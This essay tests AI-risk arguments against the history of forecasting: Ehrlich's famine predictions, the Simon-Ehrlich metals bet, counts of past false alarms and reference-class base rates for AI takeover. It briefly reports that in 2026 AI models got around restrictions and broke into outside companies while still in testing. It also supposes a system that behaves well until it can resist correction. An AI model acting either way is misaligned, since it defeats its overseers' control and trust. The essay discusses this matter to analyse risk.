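Ehrlich was very definite about his forecasts in *The Population Bomb*. Early editions opened by declaring that the battle to feed humanity was over and that "in the 1970s hundreds of millions of people will starve to death", whatever crash programmes were started at that point. Later editions changed "the 1970s" to the 1970s and 1980s. Ehrlich also claimed that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world's death rate, and he did not see how India could possibly feed 200 million more people by 1980.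 He wrote that he had yet to meet anyone familiar with the situation who thought India would be self-sufficient in food by 1971. He removed that sentence from the 1971 edition.

Many people agreed with him. William and Paul Paddock put the year they predicted for the famine in the title of their bestseller, *Famine 1975!* (1967), and the American ambassador to India told a Senate subcommittee in 1965 that the approaching famine threatened "the most colossal catastrophe in history".

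### What happened to food and births

The world's death rate fell from 13 per 1,000 people in 1965–74 to 10 per 1,000 in 1985–90. Famines in Bangladesh, Ethiopia, Cambodia and elsewhere killed an estimated few million people in the 1970s, perhaps one or two per cent of the number Ehrlich forecast. War and bad government were major causes of these famines. In 2009 Ehrlich suggested that 200 to 300 million people had died of hunger since 1968, a figure that must include chronic undernourishment as well as famine. Even that figure averages 5 to 7.5 million deaths a year, while his forecast required at least 20 million.

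Since 1968 the population has more than doubled and calories per person have risen by about 24%, so the total food supply must have grown about two and a half times. Most of the increase came from higher yields. Average cereal yields rose from about 1.4 tonnes per hectare in the early 1960s to about 4 tonnes today.

India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970, or about 10% a year, while the population grew by a little over 2% a year. Indian farmers had begun to plant short, high-yielding wheat that the American agronomist Norman Borlaug had bred in Mexico, and to give it more fertiliser and water. This was the start of the Green Revolution. By 2010 India had almost 1.2 billion people, more than twice as many as when Ehrlich wrote, and the mass starvation he predicted had not happened.

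Births also fell, from about five children per woman in the late 1960s to a little over two now. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *'Birth dearth' worries pale in comparison to overpopulation*, Ehrlich himself attributed the decline to education (especially of women), new jobs for women, contraception and the rising cost of a large family. By one estimate, the world's population growth rate peaked in 1968, the year his book came out.

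The fall in births can't explain why the 1970s passed without the predicted great famine. A lower birth rate takes decades to make much difference to the number of people to feed, and the world still gained almost 900 million people between 1968 and 1980. The premise about growth therefore held long enough to test the rest of the argument, and what failed was the premise about food, along with the claim that no improvement in harvests would come in time.

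Ehrlich's alarm was reasonable, since India's monsoon had failed in both 1965 and 1966 and the country was relying on American wheat. But Mexico had become self-sufficient in wheat in the 1950s, thanks partly to Borlaug's varieties. India bought 18,000 tonnes of the seed in 1966 and brought in a record harvest in the spring of 1968, just as Ehrlich's book appeared. Nobody could be sure that the improvement would last or spread to rice, but the evidence at the time was good enough to make it reckless to announce that no crash programme could work when one was already working.

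### The bet on five metals

The economist Julian Simon thought that shortages tend to correct themselves. When a material gets scarce, its price rises, and people then use less of it, look for new deposits, recycle, and invent substitutes. In 1980 he challenged Ehrlich to choose any raw materials and any date more than a year away, and Simon bet that the materials would be cheaper by then.

Ehrlich and two colleagues chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and on paper bought $200 worth of each at September 1980 prices. If the same quantities cost more than $1,000 in September 1990, after allowing for inflation, Simon would pay the difference. If they cost less, Ehrlich would pay. All five metals became cheaper, even though the world's population grew by more than 800 million over the decade. Tin and tungsten fell by more than 60%, and copper fell by about 24%, which cost Ehrlich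 $48. In October 1990 Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07.

Simon's victory became a standard anecdote in economics textbooks, and several researchers have since asked whether he was lucky. *Luck or Skill?* (Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski, 2009) reran the bet for every ten-year period from 1900 to 2007. Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025) looked at each metal separately, one decade at a time. HumanProgress' *Luck or Insight?* divided prices by American blue-collar pay to find how long a worker had to work to buy the metals. It also tested excluding wartime, because the original contract was void if the United States was at war on the final day.

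| Who reran the bet | Measure | How often Ehrlich wins |
|---|---|---|
| Kiel and colleagues | Price after inflation, all five metals together | 61% |
| Our World in Data | Price after inflation, each metal separately | About half the time |
| HumanProgress | Price relative to wages | 46% |
| HumanProgress, without wartime | Price relative to wages | 30% |

The results in the first two rows differ less than they appear to. The 98 periods that Kiel and colleagues studied overlap heavily, and 108 years contain only about ten separate decades, so a result of 61% is hard to tell from an even split. Their finding that Ehrlich would have made an average profit of 10.5% is also weaker than it seems. If a price doubles in one decade and halves in the next, he gains 100% and then loses 50%, an average gain of 25%, even though the price is back where it started.

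HumanProgress measures the price of metals relative to wages. Wages can rise for reasons unrelated to mining, so metals can become more affordable without becoming more plentiful. Emmett and Grabowski (2022), in *Better lucky than good*, side with Ehrlich and find that he should have won more often than not with a more carefully chosen portfolio.

A single decade of prices was a poor test of the two men's disagreement. Recessions, cartels and speculators can all move the price of tin, regardless of how much is left in the ground. The long-run record is more informative and favours Simon. According to Our World in Data, the world now produces 40 times as much copper a year as in 1900, and 250 times as much nickel, yet the prices of the five metals are not much different after inflation.

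The bet also did not test the forecast that had made Ehrlich famous, which was about food and was already failing when the two men signed the contract. The bet is good evidence against the narrower idea that a growing population must soon make raw materials more expensive, but it provides very little evidence about whether people can cope with other kinds of danger.

Ehrlich was unimpressed by his defeat. In a remark that the environmental writer Donella Meadows recorded, he compared Simon to a man who jumps off the Empire State Building and says how well things are going as he passes the tenth floor. Some disasters do look like that to the people living through them. But a person who makes this comparison after every good decade will never have to admit a mistake, so he should say roughly when he expects the disaster.

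Ehrlich and the climatologist Stephen Schneider later offered Simon a second set of bets. They listed 15 trends that they expected to get worse over ten years, including global temperature, carbon dioxide in the air, the fish catch per person and the area of tropical forest. Simon refused, comparing the offer to a bet on the state of the running track when he wanted to bet on the athletes. His objection was fair for some of the items, since less farmland per person may only mean that each field yields more. But by a later count, he would have lost 11 of the 15 bets.

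### Ehrlich's defence and the cost of believing him

Ehrlich, who died in March 2026, never gave up his main argument. In *The Population Bomb Revisited*, Ehrlich and Ehrlich (2009) wrote that the basic message of *The Population Bomb* was even more important forty years later, and that the book's worst flaw might be that it was too optimistic. Elsewhere they admitted that some predictions were wrong, but described them as illustrations and said that warnings like theirs had prompted people to act.

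The opening lines of *The Population Bomb* are hard to read as an illustration. The claim that the warning prompted action is stronger, because fear of famine did persuade governments and foundations to pay for crop research and family planning. But if crash programmes prevented the famine, Ehrlich was wrong to say that none could. Borlaug had also started work in Mexico in 1944, 24 years before the book was published.

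At the end of the book, the Ehrlichs considered that they might be wrong and said their proposals would benefit humanity anyway. Those proposals included higher taxes on parents for each extra child and an end to food aid for countries they considered hopeless, such as India. Ehrlich also supported compulsory sterilisation for Indian men with three or more children.

During the Emergency of 1975–77, when Indira Gandhi's government suspended civil liberties, Indian officials sterilised about six million men in a single year to slow population growth. They threatened many with loss of pay, rations or housing, and about 2,000 men died after botched operations. China limited most couples to one child, or in some cases two, from about 1980 until 2015, and local officials forced many women to have abortions.

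*The Population Bomb* was not the only cause of these policies. India had had a family planning programme since 1952, and many officials shared the same fears. But the policies disprove the assurance that acting on the forecast could do no harm. Bangladesh, meanwhile, lowered its birth rate from nearly seven children per woman to a little over two, mainly by offering contraception to people who wanted it.

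Critics of AI warnings take this history as a reason to avoid drastic measures. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that policies designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. How much harm a mistaken policy does depends on the measure. A rule that let a government decide who may own a powerful computer could do lasting damage if the danger were imaginary, whereas an unnecessary safety test would mostly waste money. The suffering in India is evidence about how careful people should be when they act on a forecast, not about whether the forecast was true.

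### A missing premise about adaptation

Set beside the case for alarm about AI, the overpopulation argument looks like this:

| The overpopulation argument | The AI argument |
|---|---|
| The number of people is growing exponentially. | The abilities of AI systems are growing exponentially. |
| The food supply can't keep pace. | Methods for controlling these systems can't keep pace. |
| No adjustment will come in time. | No adjustment will come in time. |
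| So hundreds of millions of people will starve. | So people will lose control of AI, with catastrophic results. |

Critics complain that the AI version usually leaves the third row unstated, and they are often right. Katja Grace's three premises, for example, describe what AI systems will want and be able to do, but not what people will do once they notice something going wrong. Someone who relies only on the first two rows leaves out the kind of response that proved Ehrlich wrong.

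Narayanan and Kapoor give reasons to expect adaptation. In their 2025 essay, they distinguish between inventing AI methods, building useful products and adopting those products, and they expect the whole process to transform society over decades. One of their examples is a tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in its maker's own checks, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Experiences like this make people cautious about using AI where mistakes could do serious harm. In a later guide on their site, AI as Normal Technology, they add that AI's benefits and harms occur when people deploy it, not when they develop it. That leaves many steps between a new ability and its effects, and many opportunities to intervene.

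The best-known reply is AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, also from 2025. It objects that the boldest users set the pace, not cautious hospitals. There were still no good AI tools for detecting sepsis, but 76% of doctors in one study were already using ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions, mostly without their institutions' involvement. More importantly, the companies that build AI can use it for their own research without waiting for anyone. The AI Futures Project expects this to produce a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years.

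Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the main obstacles lie outside AI systems, so a system can't remove them by improving its own design. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies.

### Where the two cases differ

Ehrlich's forecast relied on a better-understood mechanism than forecasts of AI catastrophe do. Everyone understands how people starve, and in 1968 there were good statistics on births, harvests and farmland. Nobody has comparable figures for how an AI system might take control from people. If anything, this strengthens the parallel, because Ehrlich's argument failed even with better-supported premises. However, experts also understood the remedy for hunger fairly well, since plant breeders had been raising yields for decades. Researchers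 who want to control a system more capable than themselves have no such record to build on.

India's wheat harvest grew about five times as fast as its population in the late 1960s, so farmers could catch up even though they had started late. For AI, the relevant comparison is between how fast its abilities grow and how fast people's ability to manage them grows, and nobody knows how to measure the second. Narayanan and Kapoor show how slowly institutions change by observing that air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology. But regulators are institutions too, so whatever delays the adoption of AI in hospitals may also delay the rules meant to keep it safe, while AI companies face few such delays.

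The feedback Simon relied on is weaker for AI. A shortage of wheat raises its price, which rewards farmers who grow more. Metal shortages gave buyers a reason to look for substitutes, and WFDD, an American public radio station, gives the example of companies that switched from aluminium to plastic packaging. An AI company loses customers if its product is unreliable, but it can earn a great deal from a system that is useful today and dangerous later. Most of the loss in a catastrophe would fall on people who were never its customers.

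Many of the trends that Simon refused to bet on involve things with no market price, and he would have done worst on those. AI is more like carbon dioxide than copper in this respect. Laws can take the place of prices, as they have with some kinds of air pollution, but only if governments pass them.

Finally, people can correct mistakes about food while they are making them. One bad harvest kills far fewer people than a permanent failure of agriculture would, and others can learn from it. India's government bought the new seed partly because two monsoons had failed. AI has also produced warnings, such as the break-ins of 2026, after which companies searched their records and changed their tests. That counts in favour of Narayanan and Kapoor. But the models broke into outside companies while they were still being tested, which fits poorly with their claim that harm comes with deployment. And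 a system that behaved well until it was strong enough to resist correction would give no such warning.

None of this shows that adaptation will fail, and an AI pessimist can't simply assume it will. But an optimist can't draw confidence from the Green Revolution without explaining what would serve the function that prices and bad harvests served then. The people behind the Green Revolution also took the danger seriously. When Borlaug accepted the Nobel Peace Prize in 1970, he warned that his wheat had won only a breathing space, and that the success would not last unless population growth slowed too.

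## What the record of false alarms can show

Ehrlich's forecast of famine resembles the case for alarm about AI step by step. Critics also cite past fears that have almost nothing in common with that case except that people were afraid. The best-known example is coffee. In the seventeenth century, kings worried that coffee houses would breed rebellion, and in 2024 an online thread presented their worry as a lesson for people who fear AI. The AI pioneer Yann LeCun has made the comparison too, according to the blogger algon33. The argument runs like this:

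1. People once feared that coffee would do great harm.
2. Coffee turned out to be harmless.
3. So AI will turn out to be harmless too.

### Why one harmless scare proves so little

In a 2024 essay, Scott Alexander called this the "coffeepocalypse" argument and tried to find a version that makes sense. He parodied it by saying that somebody once thought halibut weren't a kind of fish and was wrong, so AI is a kind of fish. The parody shows that we can't infer one person's mistake from someone else's. But the fears about coffee and AI are both predictions that something new will do harm, and the mistake about halibut isn't, so a defender can say that the parody leaves out the part of the argument that matters.

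He also looked for a general rule behind the story. One candidate is that most technologies turn out well, but people tell the same kind of story about overpopulation and global cooling, which aren't technologies. Another is that the world never ends, but the people who feared overpopulation expected a great many deaths, not human extinction, and the Black Death and the Second World War show that disasters on that scale do happen.

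The coffee example may also be meant as an existence proof that a warning can be wrong. That refutes only someone who is completely certain of disaster, and few people are. Alexander points out that one lottery winner gives you no reason to doubt that your own ticket will lose. He admits that his own side uses a similar argument when it cites the physicist Ernest Rutherford's mistaken dismissal of nuclear energy.

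The story might also work as a reminder of other panics that came to nothing, such as those over marijuana and violent video games. Alexander answers by listing dangers that people took too lightly, including tobacco, leaded petrol and the painkiller OxyContin. The reminder is useful only if false alarms are more common than neglected dangers, and he thinks nobody has shown that they are and perhaps nobody could.

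Finally, the coffee example might be one piece of evidence to weigh with the rest. Alexander compares it with the claim that Russia will win its war against Ukraine because it has good tanks. If the speaker went looking for Russian advantages, the tanks are almost no evidence of who will win, because any large army is good at something. They would be slightly better evidence if the speaker had picked an aspect of the war at random.

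Suppose you think it equally likely that 80% or 20% of past warnings were false. If someone draws one warning at random and it was false, your confidence in the 80% figure should rise from 50% to 80%. But people who cite coffee as a false alarm didn't draw it at random. If someone searches the history books until they find a false warning, your confidence should stay at 50%, because they would have found one at either rate.

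### The argument as a claim about frequency

Alexander ended his essay still puzzled about what the people who use the argument are thinking. The reminder of past panics seems the version most worth repairing, because it becomes a respectable argument once someone supplies a count:

1. Most past warnings comparable to the one about AI proved false.
2. Nothing important sets the warning about AI apart from them.
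3. So the warning about AI is probably false.

Which warnings are comparable is a large question of its own. Even if we grant that the earlier warnings are comparable and that most were false, the conclusion is fairly modest. Suppose 95 out of 100 comparable warnings were false. The next one then has a 5% chance of being true before anyone looks at the evidence for it. If that evidence is four times as likely to turn up when a warning is true as when it is false, the odds rise from 5:95 to 20:95, a probability of about 17%.

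A record like that should lower the confidence of people who are nearly certain of doom, and of people whose only evidence is that experts are alarmed. It doesn't justify ignoring the danger, since hardly anyone would board a plane with a 5% chance of crashing. To lower the starting probability to one in a thousand, a critic would need a record of thousands of comparable warnings, nearly all of them false, and the existing counts cover a few dozen.

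### Three attempts to count

Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong, who study forecasting methods, looked for precedents for the alarm over global warming to predict how it would turn out. They collected 71 suggestions from experts and the literature and kept 26 (Green 2011, *The Global Warming Alarm*). Each had to be a forecast of human catastrophe caused by people's effects on the physical environment, have the support of experts, politicians and the media, and come with calls for strong action.

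The two men separately scored each forecast +1 if it was accurate, 0 if there was little or no effect, and −1 if things moved in the opposite direction. Armstrong, Green and Soon (2011), in *Research to date on Forecasting for the Manmade Global Warming Alarm*, told a committee of the US Congress that none of the 26 forecasts had been accurate. They said governments had intervened in 23 cases, never effectively, and had done harm in 20.

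The list of 26 makes this hard to believe, because it includes two dangers that were real, lung disease from asbestos and the effects of leaded petrol on the brain. In *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles*, the statistician Gelman (2013) liked the general method but disputed the scores for the two cases he knew about. One was radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses. Green and Armstrong scored it −1, which implies that radon at home saves lives, but most experts think it causes several thousand cancers a year in the United States. Correcting the scores for asbestos, leaded petrol and radon alone would make three of the 26 forecasts accurate, or about 12%.

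Green and Armstrong sensibly asked people with different views to suggest cases, but they did the scoring themselves after concluding that the global warming alarm was "an anti-scientific political movement". They called the findings preliminary and invited other people to score the cases. Even if all 26 warnings had been false, the true rate could still be as high as one in nine, because a run of 26 false warnings would then turn up about 5% of the time.

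Hansen and Tickner reached the opposite conclusion in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. Their chapter appears in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), a collection of case studies, most of them about warnings that people ignored until the harm was done. Hansen and Tickner looked for the reverse mistake, acting on a false alarm. They drew on *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007), a review of 88 cases that other writers had described as false alarms.

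A case counted as a genuine false alarm only if regulators had acted against the suspected risk and scientists later had "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the risk didn't exist. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks. In another third, the scientists hadn't settled the matter. Most of the rest failed the definition in other ways, and only four passed:

- American farmers planted extra maize in 1971 because the government wrongly expected a plant disease to ruin the harvest again.
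- The United States required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, which causes bladder cancer in rats but apparently not in people.
- The American government tried to vaccinate the whole population against a swine flu epidemic in 1976, and the epidemic never came.
- American regulators were slow to allow the irradiation of food, which kills germs and proved to be safe.

Allan Mazur of Syracuse University made a third count. He studied 31 public warnings from 1948 to 1971 about the health risks of technology and judged 18 valid and 13 mistaken, according to Resources' review of his book *True Warnings and False Alarms*.

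| Who counted | Starting list | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | 26 environmental alarms | None accurate |
| Hansen and Tickner | 88 cases that someone had called false alarms | 4 genuine false alarms |
| Mazur | 31 health warnings, 1948–1971 | 18 valid, 13 mistaken |

### Why the counts disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from how the researchers classified warnings that were partly right. In the 1980s, many people feared that acid rain would do widespread damage to forests. An American government assessment in 1996 found no known harm to most forests, but it did find damage to some sensitive ones, especially spruce and fir high in the eastern mountains. Hansen and Tickner therefore class acid rain as a real risk. Green and Armstrong score a minor effect as 0 and count the same warning as inaccurate, so the two teams could disagree about the warning even if they agreed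 on how much damage occurred.

They also treat doubtful cases differently. When scientists can't say whether mobile phones cause brain tumours after decades of use, Hansen and Tickner leave the case open, so it doesn't count as a false alarm. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, complained that the 2007 review went further and labelled many highly uncertain risks as real, for example by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values. He thought this might explain why the reviewers found so few false alarms. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases somewhat differently, but stand by their main finding.

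More importantly, Hansen and Tickner were asking how often governments regulate harmless things. They excluded the false claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism and a claimed link between coffee and pancreatic cancer, because no government had restricted either product. Both would belong in a count of false warnings. Their starting list also contained only cases that somebody had already called false alarms, so 4 out of 88 is the share of those accusations that met a strict definition, not the share of all warnings that prove false.

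Mazur's count is the best of the three for that purpose. He took his cases from a 1977 book by Edward Lawless, who had picked them as public controversies before anyone could know how many of them would turn out. But Lawless followed no strict rule in choosing them, and Mazur had to judge each one himself. With only 31 cases, the true share of valid warnings could easily be anywhere from about 40% to 75%, though even 40% is far from a record in which warnings always fail.

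Mazur also looked for signs that distinguish true warnings from false ones. Warnings that came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution were true more than twice as often as those that came from officials or campaigners. A warning was also more likely to be true if it appeared when the news wasn't full of other health scares. The amount of hype made no difference. Warnings about AI are mixed by these signs, since some come from researchers who report test results and others from open letters and bestsellers. None of Mazur's 31 cases concerned human extinction, so it would be rash to apply his percentages to AI.

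### Warnings chosen because they look silly now

Suppose that half of 100 past warnings were true. People remember 40 of the false ones as alarms but only 10 of the true ones, because true warnings, such as those about asbestos or cigarettes, soon come to seem like ordinary facts. Anyone who collects alarms from memory will then find that 80% were false, although the real figure is 50%. This distortion makes any argument from a few famous examples unreliable. A researcher can largely avoid it, as Mazur did, by using a list compiled before the outcomes were known.

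Selecting for warnings that proved right is just as easy. A collection about ignored warnings, such as the European Environment Agency's, naturally contains many of them. According to Agriculture XPRT's *Late lessons from early warnings*, the cases in the agency's earlier volume include asbestos, the ozone hole, acid rain and mad cow disease. All four are also on Green and Armstrong's list of inaccurate alarms.

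Some warnings look silly only because people remember the silliest version. In *The Doomers Were Right* (October 2025), algon33 argues that many of the mocked prophets had a point. Machines did put textile workers out of work, and books did make people worse at reciting long poems from memory. Coffee houses did help revolutionaries to organise, so a king had reason to worry about them. Alexander also notes this, and he thinks coffee houses contributed to the revolutions of 1688 in England and 1789 in France.

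The evidence for the claim about weavers is solid, but the claim that television and the internet destroyed people's ability to read difficult books is much more doubtful. algon33 concedes that the prophets got many details wrong, that they often predicted the ruin of society when the real effect was smaller, and that the benefits were worth it on the whole. So these cases support modest warnings about AI, such as that it will cost some people their jobs, more than they support warnings of extinction, because a prediction that everyone will die isn't partly right if a few people lose their livelihoods.

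### Warnings that people acted on

In the 1970s chemists warned that CFCs, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would damage the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. Scientists reported a hole over Antarctica in 1985, governments agreed two years later to phase out the gases, and the layer has begun to recover. The worst predicted increases in skin cancer did not happen. Armstrong and colleagues list the warning among their inaccurate alarms, but it was about what would happen if people kept using CFCs, and people stopped using them.

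The year 2000 computer bug is harder to judge. Many programs stored only the last two digits of the year, and engineers feared that banks, power stations and hospitals would fail when 99 became 00. Programmers spent years correcting the software, the United Nations set up a centre to coordinate the work, and very little went wrong on the day. But countries that had spent much less, such as Italy and South Korea, also had few problems. Software fixed elsewhere may explain some of their success, but the comparison suggests that part of the expense was unnecessary.

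These cases show how to test the claim that a predicted disaster didn't happen because people heeded the warning. Scientists could measure the damage to the ozone layer before governments acted and show that CFCs caused it. For the computer bug, they could compare places that prepared with places that didn't. Without such a test, anyone whose prediction failed can claim that their warning prevented the disaster, much as Ehrlich did.

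This weakens Green and Armstrong's record considerably, because governments intervened in 23 of their 26 cases. In those cases, the absence of a disaster doesn't by itself show that the forecast was wrong. They would answer that none of the interventions worked, but that claim depends on the same scoring that counted asbestos as a false alarm.

A precaution can also be reasonable when the danger never arrives. The swine flu programme of 1976 began after a new strain infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey and killed one. The strain resembled the virus behind the pandemic of 1918–19, which killed 40 to 50 million people. The government vaccinated 40 million Americans, some of whom died as a result. Hansen and Tickner doubt that the decision was wrong given what scientists knew. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic. In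 hindsight that would have been the better plan, though officials feared they couldn't distribute the doses in time.

### Warnings that would leave no survivors

If a warning of human extinction came true, nobody would be left to record it. Any record that people can consult therefore contains only false warnings of this kind, whether the real danger was large or small. Some people conclude that the record is worthless.

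Our survival is some evidence that past dangers were not very great, even though we could not have observed our own extinction. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a firing squad of expert marksmen, all of whom miss. The prisoner could not have wondered about it if they had hit him, but he should still suspect that they missed on purpose. Suppose there had been ten serious warnings of extinction, each with a 50% chance of being right. Humanity would have had only about one chance in 1,000 of surviving them all, so the warnings were probably not that reliable.

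But ten false warnings can't rule out smaller risks. If each had a 5% chance of being right, humanity would have survived all ten about 60% of the time, and at 1% each, about 90% of the time. The true number of false warnings may also be lower than ten. In late 2024 the investor Sarah Guo said that people had once thought everything from trains to electricity would end the world. A supporter of AI safety work looked into this. She found that Victorian doctors had worried about "railway madness" and that New Yorkers had wanted overhead cables buried after several fatal accidents, but she found no sign that experts had expected either technology to kill everyone.

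The problem of missing survivors doesn't affect warnings about wars, epidemics or famines, which leave plenty of witnesses. A critic who says that people always exaggerate disasters can test the claim on those warnings, but the record can't show whether it also holds for warnings about extinction.

### Crying wolf about AI

Some critics say that people who warn about AI already have a bad record of their own. The journalist Kevin Roose, who moderated the discussion in which Guo spoke, described a "crying wolf problem" in which people start to discount the warnings because companies keep releasing new systems and the world doesn't end.

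Critics often mention GPT-2, a language model remembered as "too dangerous to release", but OpenAI held it back for several months in 2019 because it was worried about misinformation and similar misuse, not extinction. A better example is a 2023 report by The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance. It proposed strict rules for models trained with more than 10²³ calculations, on the grounds that they might threaten humanity's existence if seriously misaligned. Meta had already released a model above that threshold, and no catastrophe followed.

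The usual reply is that a proposed rule isn't a prediction. A town that requires fire escapes doesn't expect every building to burn down. The same supporter of AI safety work asked on Twitter for specific predictions of an AI catastrophe that had since failed, and got none that she thought qualified. Fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, and many of them probably shared her views, so she could have missed some. Critics also accuse Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, of crying wolf, but she pointed out that he said in 2023 that AI smarter than people would arrive in 5 to 20 years, so his forecast can't be called a failure before 2043.

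The reply is correct but incomplete, because a proposal to treat a model as a possible threat to humanity still implies that the threat isn't negligible. If campaigners demand emergency rules at one threshold after another, and models cross each one without serious trouble, other people have good reason to trust the campaigners' choice of thresholds less. These false alarms would not show that a much more capable system is safe.

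The break-ins of 2026 also count against the charge of crying wolf. People had warned for years that AI systems would get around restrictions to finish a task, and several models did, although the damage was small. Warnings of a takeover remain untested. The supporter who defended them wrote in early 2025 that if no AI able to take power from people appeared within ten years, it would be fair to say that the AI safety movement had cried wolf.

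## Choosing a reference class for something that has never happened

Someone who judges the warning about AI by counting past false alarms is using a reference class. A reference class is a set of past cases that a forecaster uses to estimate how likely an outcome is in a new case. The frequency of that outcome in the set is called the base rate. If 30 of the last 100 restaurants to open in a town closed within a year, the base rate of closure is 30%, which is a sensible first estimate for the next restaurant, even if its menu looks good.

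### How reference class forecasting works

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed the method in 1979 as a remedy for over-optimistic plans. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, retells Kahneman's story about a team writing a new curriculum for Israeli high schools. The members guessed they would need 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how long similar teams had taken. He realised that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He also thought his own team was slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the result.

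The expert had made his first guess from what he knew about the project itself, which Kahneman calls the inside view. His second answer came from the record of similar projects, the outside view. To take the outside view systematically, a forecaster follows three steps:

1. Find a class of similar past projects, broad enough to give useful statistics but narrow enough to be truly comparable.
2. Work out how the outcomes in that class were distributed.
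3. Place the new project in that distribution, and depart from it only on evidence that the project is different.

British planners first used the method in 2004, for a proposed tram line in Edinburgh. The promoters expected the line to cost £255 million and added 25% for contingencies and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. The comparison class contained 46 rail projects, according to *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013). Half of such projects had gone over budget by more than 40%, and a fifth by more than 57%. For an 80% chance of staying within budget, the promoters therefore needed

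£255 million × 1.57 = £400 million.

The method suits railways because cities keep building them and somebody records what they cost. A forecaster doesn't have to foresee a burst water main or a bankrupt contractor, since past overruns already include the cost of such problems. Forecasts also tend to be too low, whereas honest miscalculations should fall on both sides of the true cost. Rail projects cost 45% more than forecast on average, and 70 years of data show no improvement.

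Planners can choose the wrong class even for a project as familiar as a tram. Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2018) found in *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* that the planners' 2005 business case had treated the tram as standard civil engineering. In the study the planners used, that class consisted of three road projects. Roads overrun less than railways, and the equivalent allowance for a road is 32%, which would have given the 2004 line a budget of about £337 million instead of £400 million. The tram Edinburgh eventually built went 52% over budget after inflation. One result can't validate a method, but the rail figures would have prepared the city for that overrun much better than the road figures.

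### One event, many classes

It was odd to class a tram with roads, because trams run on rails. Often no class is so clearly right. Suppose an insurer wants to know how likely a 50-year-old man who smokes but also runs marathons is to die within ten years. In this invented example, 6% of men his age die in that time, as do 12% of the smokers and 2% of the marathon runners. All three rates can be correct, and he belongs to all three groups.

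An insurer estimating the risk of death for a man who smokes and runs marathons may get one figure from data on smokers and another from data on marathon runners. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A narrower class, such as marathon runners who smoke, may have too few members to give a reliable figure. If the insurer also adds the man's job, diet and home town, he will soon be the only member of his class, leaving no deaths from which to estimate his risk. Some people try to avoid the problem by treating probabilities as degrees of belief instead of frequencies. The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that this approach faces another form of the same problem, because a sensible degree of belief also depends on which facts about the man one takes into account.

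In practice, insurers choose reference classes well enough because they have data on millions of policies. They can measure how much smoking and running each affect the risk of death, then check their estimates against later deaths. Nobody can check a reference class for human extinction this way.

### Six classes for AI

The most systematic attempt to find base rates for AI is the 2023 exercise that produced starting estimates of 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 for extinction by 2070. Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, used six broad classes. From each he estimated the chance that superhuman AI causes human extinction, the share of humanity's resources that it will control, or both. These are his average figures for a period of fifty years:

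| Reference class | Chance of extinction | AI control of resources |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a much more intelligent species | 6.7% | 6% |
| Other supposed extinction threats, such as asteroids and bioweapons | 0.005% | – |
| Earlier inventions | 3.9% | 14% |
| AI systems so far | 0.07% | 31% |
| Products with serious defects | 2.3% | – |
| Governments and corporations | – | 20% |

The first row shows how much the base rate depends on how the class is defined. About half of the species of very large animals died out soon after humans reached them. If the arrival of humans is the only comparable event, the base rate of extinction is 50%. But other great apes are intelligent too, and as far as Freitas-Groff knows, none of them has wiped out another species. Counting the same extinctions but averaging over all eight species of great ape gives a rate of about 6%, and averaging over some 450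 species of primate gives 0.1%.

Choosing among these figures requires deciding whether advanced AI would stand to us as we stood to the mammoths, or only as gorillas did, which is much the same question as whether AI could take control from people. Freitas-Groff gives this class more weight than any other, so choosing a base rate reopens the dispute that the base rate was supposed to settle.

The row for earlier inventions has a different weakness. No invention has ever wiped out humanity, so the observed frequency is zero, but a short run of luck doesn't prove that there is no risk. Freitas-Groff uses a standard correction. If people have survived n threatening inventions, the estimated chance that the next one kills everyone is

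0.5 / (n + 1).

The estimate is 4.5% with ten inventions on the list and 0.6% with eighty. It depends on how many inventions somebody thought threatening enough to include, and on the starting assumption behind the formula, as Freitas-Groff acknowledges. The formula is easy to parody: humanity has survived ten kinds of hat, so there is a 4.5% chance that the eleventh will kill us all. That is absurd because we already have good reason to think hats harmless. The formula assumes no such knowledge, so someone who uses it for AI has to argue separately that we don't have similar reason to think AI harmless.

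Combining the rows also requires choosing how to average them. The ordinary average of 10% and 0.001% is about 5%, while their geometric mean, the square root of their product, is 0.1%. For the full set of classes, the ordinary average is about 4% and the geometric mean is 0.03%, so the method of averaging changes the answer more than a hundredfold.

Freitas-Groff's figures for control are much higher, from 5% to 60%, and he calls this a distinctive result of the exercise. Some are shares of the economy and others are chances that a major invention transforms society, and he admits that these are different things. They should not be read as the probability of a hostile takeover, partly because AI could run a large part of the economy while people decide what it does. Still, the gap between the two columns is a reminder that AI could become extremely powerful without killing anyone.

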